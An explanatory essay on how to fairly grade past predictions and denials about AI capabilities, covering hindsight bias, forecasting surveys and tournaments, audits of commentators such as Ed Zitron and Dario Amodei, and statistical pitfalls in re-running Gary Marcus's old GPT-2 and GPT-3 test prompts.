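Suppose two people said in 2020 that a model could not add large numbers. One argued that no machine can do anything its programmers did not write in. The other had tested the model carefully and seen it fail, without knowing that the number format might be to blame. A scorecard that records only whether a claim was correct would reward the first person despite the bad argument if the model lacked the ability, and penalise the second despite the careful test if the model had it. Neither mark would help much in deciding whose judgement to trust next time.

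A long record is more informative than one result. In a comment under Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that he thought some of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts rested on little more than the assumption that one thing will grow exponentially because others have. But many of Kurzweil's past predictions had come true, more than Norvig's own, and over time Norvig has leaned towards Kurzweil's side. This is a reasonable use of outcomes, because luck can explain one good forecast from a doubtful method but becomes a less likely explanation as the good forecasts add up, provided that somebody also counts the bad ones.

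Aaronson wrote the post in December 2023, after critics brought up a podcast he had recorded in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI. Aaronson said in it that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but had no idea how long it would take. His "uncertainty was in the exponent", and for all he knew it could take thousands of years.

In 2023 Aaronson agreed that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance of a transformation within a decade or so. In his defence, he argued that hardly anyone had predicted what neural networks would do from about 2012 on, and that most experts had missed it too. Yudkowsky had apparently expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but the progress came from engineers making neural networks bigger. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to the right answer. When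 the evidence appeared, around the time of the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a position at OpenAI. One commenter told him that his reasons had been right even though his conclusion was wrong, and that the reverse was true of Yudkowsky.

Aaronson judges himself more harshly. He had thought of his position as radical uncertainty, but he had asked for proof only from people who expected dramatic change, not from people who expected things to stay as they were. He concluded that one must never use ignorance as an excuse to assume that everything will stay basically the same. If he is right, someone could have pointed out the mistake in his reasoning in 2009, so a scorer can hold it against him without relying on hindsight. The same is not true of his failure to foresee large language models.

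People can make the same mistake with an interpretive default. Someone who says of a system "we can't know whether it understands" and then treats it exactly as if it doesn't understand has adopted a deflationary default while claiming to have none. Treating it exactly as if it does understand would be just as one-sided.

Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet ought to be far better than the existing ones, and supposing that the experts had some good reason for not building it. This recollection deserves less weight than the rest of his defence because he cites no record from that year. It may be accurate, but Fischhoff and Beyth's work gives us reason to check memories of this kind.

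### What forecasters wrote down

Dated forecasts record what people expected, so no one has to rely on memory. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a history essay. The writer Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found it hard to call them anything but "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the forecast for the essay was exactly right.

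Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the researchers did badly. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all before the median predicted date and eight of them outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. The median prediction for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series was 2027, although a program had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019. Planned Obsolescence likewise concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

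Alexander suspects that the researchers' good result in the 2016 survey was partly luck. People may choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date. Someone who answers "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 will look prescient the first time and foolish the second if the event comes in 2023. If the researchers had only been doing this, their forecast dates would have been six years later in the second survey, but the date for the median milestone was three years later. Their answers in 2016 also depended heavily on wording. The median date was 2061 for machines that outdo human workers at every task, but 2138 for machines that could replace workers in every occupation.

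The graders' own choices explain more of the difference between the verdicts:

- **Which milestones count.** Planned Obsolescence noticed that in the 2016 survey, progress in games and robotics had been slower than expected and progress in language and programming faster. Alexander's "just right" averages these errors. Someone scoring a dispute about language models would care mostly about the language milestones, on which the researchers had expected too little.
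- **When the grading happens.** No median date in the 2022 survey was earlier than 2024. In 2023 a forecast could therefore have turned out too slow, but none could yet have turned out too fast. The score of nine to nil was lopsided partly for this reason, though it doesn't excuse the forecasts about things that AI had already done.
- **What counts as reaching a milestone.** Alexander's tables mark speech transcription and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey, but as not achieved when he grades the 2022 one. If he had used the second marking throughout, AI would have beaten the 2016 forecasts on four milestones instead of six.

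Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems because participants predict a score on a fixed test by a fixed date. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran one on two tests for language models: MATH, which has problems from high-school competitions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The participants were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests), and they greatly underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt reported that he had expected even less progress than they did.

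A larger tournament followed in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI tests and competitions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. The same general progress improved the results on all four, so the four mistakes are not independent. But the participants were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air and about the cost of green hydrogen, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the mistakes on AI.

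AI progress in 2025 did not surprise everyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Their median forecast was close on most of the tests, but it underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 13% (superforecasters) | 50% |
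| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57% (superforecasters) | 68% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | Happened in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
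| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

The people who made the last five forecasts were an unusual group. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, while the 2022 tournament asked about several years. Their success does not show that the other forecasters should have known better, but it does show that people's memory that nobody saw the results coming is as unreliable as their memory that they knew all along.

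More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow again. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected models to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

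The same survey repeated a question asked nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the institute has both sets of answers, it could repeat Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment by asking these people to recall their first answers.

Mathematics produced one of the largest errors. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. The institute's panel did better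 in one respect, with the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. These experts would get credit from a grader who checks only whether they put the odds above 50%, but probably not from one who checks whether they expected it so soon.

Graders also disagree about how accurate the heads of AI companies have been. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" predictions, had marked only one of five settled forecasts as correct by September 2026. The misses included predictions by the heads of several AI companies. The website counts a prediction as a miss if it has not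 come true by its deadline, while Todd gives credit for being nearly on time. Tracking the loudest predictions also affects the website's results, since the boldest ones attract the most attention.

People can use these forecast records to correct their memories of how predictable the progress was. A scorer should check what well-informed people expected in 2021 before calling a denial from that year unreasonable. The records can't show which interpretive default was better, because a forecast does not commit anyone to a default.

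### Attempts to reduce the bias

Blank and colleagues report that warning people about hindsight bias has had limited success, and that researchers typically have to go to great lengths to reduce the bias substantially. Guilbault and colleagues found that, on the whole, studies that tried to reduce the bias showed effects no smaller than those that did not.

Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about making people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. This is consistent with the result of Guilbault and colleagues, who averaged over many methods, including ones that do not work.

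Before marking an old denial, a scorer of AI claims could write down how the evidence of the time might have led to a different result. For example, larger models might have stopped improving, or a celebrated success might have turned out to come from leaked answers. The list should be short, because people who have to think of ten alternatives find it difficult, take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched, and end up more convinced that the real outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three.

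Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, using more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias. An AI researcher may know better than a journalist what people believed in 2020, but could also find it easier to explain why events had to go as they did.

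Written records work well against memory distortion, because scorers don't have to remember what was claimed. They do less to stop the outcome from seeming inevitable. A scorer can read a 2021 forecast of 13%, know that the result was 50%, and still think the forecaster should have seen it coming. The surest remedy is to keep the outcome from the scorer, but for well-known AI results it's hard to find a qualified person who doesn't already know it.

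Having a language model judge earlier claims would not by itself remove the influence of knowing the outcome. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without details of race and gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore those details widened the gap between its answers and the ones it gave without them. Asking it what it would have decided without knowing the details roughly doubled the original gap. Sending a version without the details to a fresh copy of the model did work.

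That method is harder to use on old claims about AI. Even if the question leaves out a later result, that result is still in the model's training data, so the grader would have to be a model trained before the result existed.

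## Which claims are remembered and counted

Written records can correct people's memories only if somebody checks the records. Most people who argue about AI rely on the few old claims that others keep repeating, which are a poor sample of what people said at the time.

### How claims drop out of the record

Authors tend to repeat their successes. When Marcus graded his seven predictions for 2024, he also listed about a dozen other successes, such as a 2022 warning that making language models bigger would stop bringing worthwhile gains and a forecast of deaths linked to chatbots. He listed some mistakes too, including his doubt that OpenAI would get another big round of funding, and wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors". But a reader can't tell what else he predicted over those years and left out.

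Publishing the whole list beforehand solves that problem, but easy predictions can still inflate the score. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. They included forecasts that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue and that power consumption would rise, which few people would have doubted. Each of these counts as much in the total as the riskier prediction about the tasks on his list with Miles Brundage.

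A writer's opponents look for claims that failed. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter called simianwords collected remarks Ed Zitron made in 2024, including one that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". A collection like this helps a scorer find claims, but it can't show what share of Zitron's claims failed.

People drop hedges when they retell forecasts, whichever side the forecaster is on. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in 12 months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that people often misinterpret this forecast, and that Amodei did not say he expected it to happen. Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. According to Luu, a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record turned this into a forecast of collapse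 within 12 to 24 months and marked it wrong, although OpenAI had raised the money.

Audiences also reward confidence. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski's remark that nobody gets many podcast invitations by saying the market could go either way. Zalewski thinks that people who win attention with a provocative opinion can come to treat it as part of their identity. One exception is Simon Willison, who writes about AI in a measured style and who, Luu guesses, has more readers among programmers than Zitron does. Still, a scorer who starts from the most famous commentators will probably find more overconfidence than is typical.

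The type of claim a scorer looks for can bias the result. *2025 in AI predictions*, a roundup on the forum LessWrong, prioritises specific predictions about the near future because readers can check them soon. Most of those it graded had overestimated AI. The roundup warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Someone who collected old statements that AI would never do a particular thing would find too many underestimates, because people mostly remember such statements after they have been proved wrong.

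Complete records tend to look less dramatic. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Its success rate was therefore 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial successes, which would not give enthusiasts or critics much support.

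Even authors who publish their misses have to decide which version of a claim to grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reviews a scenario of very fast progress that the group published in April 2025. One measure was the length of coding task that models can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph the group had shared, which contained an error. The review gives both figures, but a supporter or an opponent could quote only the one that suits their case.

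### How many lucky records to expect

Suppose 1,000 commentators each answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. The chance that a particular commentator gets all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. On average, about 11 will get nine or more right, and about 55 will get eight or more. Their answers reflect no knowledge of AI, but it would be easy to pick out a high scorer afterwards and call them a visionary or a prescient sceptic.

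A perfect record is still evidence of skill. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 commentators have real insight and answer each question correctly 80% of the time, while the other 990 toss coins. On average, the ten produce 10 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 perfect records and the 990 produce 990/1,024 ≈ 0.97. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that a commentator is one of the insightful ten from 1% to about 53%, which is only slightly better than even.

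The answers to real questions about AI are correlated, unlike coin tosses. All ten might depend on whether models keep improving quickly, in which case someone who always answers "no" will get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. An interpretive default makes such records more likely because it gives the same answer in every unclear case. In the extreme case, where all ten questions have the same answer, if 500 commentators always said yes and 500 always said no, one group would end up with perfect records. Those 500 records would reflect only one lucky guess, since everyone in the group had the same default.

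For this reason, one person being proved right is weak evidence for that person's default, whether it was a sceptic's deflationary one or a visionary's inflationary one. It would help more to know how everyone else with the same default did, and on how many separate questions.

### "Almost right" and "only early"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes the basic method, in which each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they seemed, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock's 2005 book covers 284 experts and more than 82,000 forecasts. Because Tetlock had the original ratings, he could ask the experts who had been wrong to explain what had happened.

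In results Tetlock published in 1999, experts who had been at least 80% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Many who were wrong remained confident in the theories behind their forecasts. One common defence was that they had almost been right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the hardliners' coup of 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Another defence was that only the timing was off, since a forecast such as Quebec leaving Canada can always come true later.

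Forecasters who say they were almost right may be correct, since a coup can fail by a small margin. But Tetlock found that experts used this defence mainly after making confident forecasts that failed. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom said they had almost been wrong. Forecasters have little reason to change their minds if close calls excuse their failures but never count against their successes.

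People on both sides of the AI debate describe some forecasts as almost right. Marcus called his prediction that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment "overstated but not entirely off the mark" and suggested partial credit. On the other side, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. A year later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that he was not exactly right but was wrong only in being "too facile". This judgment carries more weight than a forecaster's own excuse because it came from someone who had expected the forecast to look laughable.

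The timing defence, that a forecast is early rather than wrong, is just as common. In 2023 Marcus suggested that people might one day see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI, referring to the office-rental company whose value collapsed. At the end of 2024 he conceded that this had not been confirmed, but added that OpenAI was "far from out of the woods". Some of Zitron's readers defend his forecasts in the same way.

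On the inflationary side, Elon Musk has kept pushing back his predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. A few weeks before that deadline, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported him saying that his company might reach AGI as soon as 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the original forecast "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. It also quotes Musk saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

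Forecasters who say they were "only early" have a much better defence once the event has happened. The same roundup includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but AI solved one in 2026, decades before the median date in the survey that Todd cites. McLau missed the deadline but still came much closer than most researchers. Nobody can say that a forecast of a crash came close when the crash has not happened. One reply to simianwords argued that nobody can time the bursting of a bubble, so Zitron's analysis matters and his predictions don't. That may be fair, but it means that no missed date could count against Zitron.

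### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Luu began the 2026 audit after seeing a screenshot of the Reddit post mocking Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic that Luu had come across. For the 2022 audit of futurists, Luu had instead used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Zitron's record was already under attack when Luu chose it, so the result can't show how well AI sceptics do in general. Luu also mentions whitequark, a critic whose reasoning seemed sound but who has a much smaller audience.

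Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed the items ChatGPT had misread, which helped Zitron because the misreadings had usually made him look wrong. Luu also left out predictions that were not yet due, untestable claims, and claims that were almost certain to come true.

The forecast that OpenAI would collapse or raise money was one of the near-certain claims. OpenAI expected its costs to exceed its revenue, so it had to find more money or fail. Luu left this forecast out, so Zitron got no credit for a correct prediction, though not an informative one. Luu also did not count false statements about the present, such as the remark that AI products had been "trapped in amber", which would have added some failures to Zitron's record.

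Luu concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer really knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Zitron also wrote that Google's chief executive should be fired for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which had 750 million by the end of the year. He argued that models would not get better at avoiding made-up answers, which would have kept AI at its 2024 level.

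In the audit, Luu criticises Zitron's reasoning as well as his results. Zitron blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine, but Luu points out that even if this were true, YouTube and Google's cloud business could still have grown. Zitron also made many of his predictions with extreme confidence, so even a few failures would have been a bad sign.

Luu found little to grade after November 2025. Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and more of his claims became open-ended. An author who stops giving dates also stops accumulating failed predictions, which a scorer should not mistake for better judgement.

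The audit had only one human grader, Luu, who disliked the material and expected the post to contain several errors. A reader pointed out that one prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Luu thought a team of independent raters would do better. Other raters might change some marks, but the figures for revenue and users don't depend on who is grading.

People may also remember Zitron as milder than he is. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, a blog post about the audit, notes that financial experts and other journalists have worried about AI spending too, but that Zitron's words are far more incendiary than many people seem to recall. If AI companies' share prices fall, a reader who remembers only a general warning could credit him for it and forget the predictions that failed.

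Most of what Luu graded has little to do with what language models are. Whether Meta makes money or OpenAI goes bankrupt does not show whether their models understand anything. In the most relevant passage, written in 2024 and quoted by simianwords, Zitron said that generative AI "probabilistically generates answers", has no "intelligence" and is limited by its architecture. He also saw no signs that it could do significantly more than it already did. Later models did far more, which is evidence against a low limit on what they can do but does not settle whether they are intelligent.

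### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei's forecast about code was a prominent inflationary claim. About seven months after making it, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". News reports repeated his statement that the forecast was "absolutely true".

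Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI was then writing about 50% of the lines added to Anthropic's shared code, and that it reached 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the figure closer to 90%. Even judging Amodei's forecast by Anthropic's code alone was generous, because he had originally spoken of "the code" in general. One of Zitron's defenders similarly narrowed one of Zitron's claims, telling simianwords that when Zitron said AI video would not be "fixed", he meant it would not become a viable business.

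Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research expected this to come true for Anthropic after about nine to 15 months. It was more troubled that Amodei had not admitted the miss, because Anthropic has an incentive to make progress look fast. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked the forecast false, and added that the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure. Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

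Amodei overestimated the speed of a change that was under way, while Zitron denied growth that already appeared in the companies' accounts. This comparison favours Amodei, but it sets one forecast against years of commentary, and the two men are not a representative sample of their camps. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show whether it understands programming.

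## Re-running old failures on newer models

Critics of language models often publish the questions that a model got wrong. Asking a newer model the same questions is a quick and easy-to-follow way to score those old denials, and correct answers seem to prove the critics wrong. But a re-test can suggest improvement where there is none, and it can miss real improvement. Both problems came up when people re-ran the questions that Gary Marcus had put to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

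### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In January 2020, Marcus described his tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. GPT-2 continues text that a user types, so Marcus wrote the beginnings of short passages and let the model finish them. It correctly continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But it wrote that someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English, and when given a passage in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, it gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about.

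GPT-3 appeared a few months later. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge, criticised it in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article that gave six examples of its failures. In one, the prompt described someone with a bad cold adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

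Marcus and Davis (2020) put all 157 tests from *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* online. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the items to be hard for AI. They had also tried items out on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, dropped those it answered reasonably, and kept no record of them. They asked researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

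Scott Alexander re-ran some of the prompts in June 2022, in *My Bet*. He had bet a reader that larger models would eliminate an image generator's silly mistakes, and he used Marcus's examples as a precedent. He gave an improved version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also gave it the six failed prompts from the magazine article. It got four clearly right, and he gave it half a point for another.

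Alexander allowed that such models might lack some kind of intelligence, as Marcus claimed, but argued that these failures were no evidence of it, because the next model usually corrected them within a year or two. In 2023 another writer gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, told it to keep its answers short, and found every answer correct. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus agreed that GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors but thought it "only quantitatively better", partly because it still made things up.

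### Re-testing only the failures

In 2022, Davis objected that Alexander had tested the new version only on prompts that GPT-3 got wrong in 2020. Alexander could therefore detect improvements but not any abilities it had lost.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore ran 80 prompts, covering almost the whole 2020 set, on the then-current version of GPT-3. They marked 40 answers as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. The 50% success rate was up from 45% in 2020, a much smaller gain than Alexander's four out of six suggests. The newer version also failed some prompts that the older one had passed. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly worked out that a log with six frogs on it has seven after two leave and three join, but the 2022 version answered five.

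Davis and Marcus explain that companies release a new model when it does better on average on their measures, but nobody makes sure it still gets every old question right. AIwire (2023) reported an example from researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June. Because the June version corrected some of the earlier mistakes, someone who re-tested only the questions missed in March would have reported an improvement.

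Davis was right about the method, but his own comparison did not keep the model's temperature setting the same. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable one, while at higher temperatures it sometimes takes a less probable one. In 2020 most of the prompts had two runs, one at temperature 0 and one at 0.7. In 2022 each prompt had one run, at 0.7. The 45% figure for 2020 therefore combines two quite different results.

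| Tests | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 0 | 48 of 82 (59%) |
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 0.7 | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| GPT-3, August 2020 | Both together | 71 of 157 (45%) |
| Improved GPT-3, June 2022 | 0.7 | 40 of 80 (50%) |

At a temperature of 0.7, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%. Thirteen prompts that had failed at 0.7 in 2020 succeeded in 2022, and only three went from success to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. But a comparison with the temperature-0 runs gives nine gains and 13 losses, so a scorer could use the same two sets of results to argue either that GPT-3 had got better or that it had got worse.

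The comparison at 0.7 is fairer but still not perfect, because the 2020 runs also used a setting that discourages repetition. The frog prompt ran only at temperature 0 in 2020, so the wrong answer in 2022 may have been a single unlucky sample.

The 2022 answers were also often longer, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake. In one story, Tessa is on her way to adopt a dog when she meets a friend who has to give one away because Katie is allergic to it. GPT-3 had Tessa adopt the friend's dog, as Davis and Marcus thought it should. But it added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since, so Davis and Marcus marked the answer as a failure.

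### How much an unchanged model seems to improve

Re-testing only the failures can make a model seem to improve even if nobody has changed it. Marcus wrote in The Gradient that GPT-2's answers "vary wildly, in one trial to the next". When answers vary like this, some of the failures in any test are due to chance, and the model will get those items right on another try. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again.

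The size of the effect depends on how the model's chances are spread over the items. Let p be the probability that the model gets an item right on a single run. It fails the item with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, it fails on the first run and passes on the second with probability p(1 − p). Writing E for the average over all the items, the expected pass rate when an unchanged model repeats its own failures is:

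E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 test items. It will fail about 50 of them the first time and pass about 25 of those the second time, so half the failures will seem to have been fixed.

Now suppose that p is 0.9 for 50 of the items and 0.1 for the other 50. The model will again fail about 50 items, but about 45 of these will be hard and five will be easy. On the second run it will pass about 4.5 of those hard items and 4.5 of those easy ones, or 18% of the 50 failures. The average score is 50% in both cases, so a scorer cannot work out the size of the effect from that score alone.

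It does set a limit, however. If q = 1 − p, the expression above equals 1 − E[q²]/E[q]. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the expression is at most 1 − E[q], the average pass rate. An unchanged model should therefore do no better on its old failures than it did on the whole test.

GPT-3 passed 45% of the 2020 tests, so at most about 45% of its failures should pass on a second try. At a 45% pass rate, four or more of six retested failures would pass about a quarter of the time, compared with only about 1% of the time at an 18% rate. Marcus suspected that Alexander's result on the six prompts was a fluke, and regression to the mean could explain it if GPT-3's answers varied enough from one try to the next.

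Chance is a less likely explanation for the results on the nine GPT-2 prompts. GPT-2 was about 20.6% accurate on a pilot benchmark by Marcus. If it would do about as well on similar prompts, an unchanged GPT-2 would get five or more of its nine failures right on a rerun only about 2% of the time.

Regression to the mean cannot explain GPT-4's score of 15 out of 15. Even if an unchanged model had a 50% chance of passing each old failure, it would pass all 15 only about once in 33,000 attempts. For an even chance of passing all 15, it would need a more than 95% chance on each, and a model that good would rarely have failed them in the first place. Something must have changed, whether GPT-4 was more capable or its training data included the prompts.

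The 2020 results also show that failures can disappear without a new model. Of the 41 failures at a temperature of 0.7, 18 were successes at temperature 0. Another 26 prompts that failed at temperature 0 were also run at 0.7, and four of them succeeded. Changing the temperature would have "fixed" 22 of these 67 failures, or about a third.

Two of the four prompts that Alexander found fixed in 2022 were among those 22. One asks how to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. At temperature 0, GPT-3's answer was to saw a door in half, and the magazine article printed that answer. At 0.7, its answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis had marked as a success in their full results. The article was openly a selection of failures, but a reader who saw only the article would have thought that GPT-3 could not solve the problem in 2020.

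Later versions of GPT-3 gave steadier answers. In March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* described a question that GPT-3 had once answered with nonsense but now gave the same sensible answer to every time. Davis and Marcus also noticed much less variation in June 2022. Regression to the mean should matter less when people re-test the failures of these later models.

If a model at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to the same prompt, p is either 0 or 1 for every item, so p(1 − p) is always 0 and an unchanged model fails every item it failed before. A pass then shows that something is different, but the difference may be trivial. One of the 2020 prompts, about choosing a jury, accidentally ended with an extra space, and GPT-3 got the arithmetic wrong. Without the space, it correctly subtracted 38 from 60. Correcting typing errors in two other prompts did not change any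 verdicts. A new model could pass an old prompt because of a similar accident, so a tester who uses temperature 0 should try several wordings of each question.

Regression to the mean favours deflationary readers when people re-run famous successes, just as it favours inflationary readers when they re-run famous failures. In December 2019 The Economist published an interview with GPT-2. According to Marcus, for every answer it printed there were four that were less coherent or less funny. Anyone who asked GPT-2 the same questions again and kept the first answers would probably think it had got worse.

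### Asking in a different way

Two tests can also give different results because the testers used different prompts, settings or tools to draw out a model's abilities. Together, these are called elicitation.

Alexander thought some of Marcus's prompts were poor ways to elicit what the model knew. The improved GPT-3 still continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus had counted as a mistake. Alexander replied that no American bothers to tell another that they speak fluent English, so Spanish was a sensible guess. When he asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English. He also reworded a prompt about keys left in a pub, and on the second attempt the model said the keys were still there. Alexander left these retries out of his count. Including them would have inflated his score, because he retried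 only prompts that had failed.

Marcus and Davis had expected this kind of reply. In MIT Technology Review they showed that the original GPT-3 could get the grape juice question right with a prompt that had a long introduction and asked it to choose between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". But they argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to trust GPT-3 with questions about what is safe to drink. A single right choice between two options is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a guess would be right half the time.

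But the article also claimed that GPT-3 does not infer that grape juice is a drink. Unreliable answers do not establish this, because a model may have the knowledge but use it only when asked in a suitable way. If a new wording produced correct answers to many similar questions, that would be evidence against the claim that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, even though users still could not rely on its answers to other wordings.

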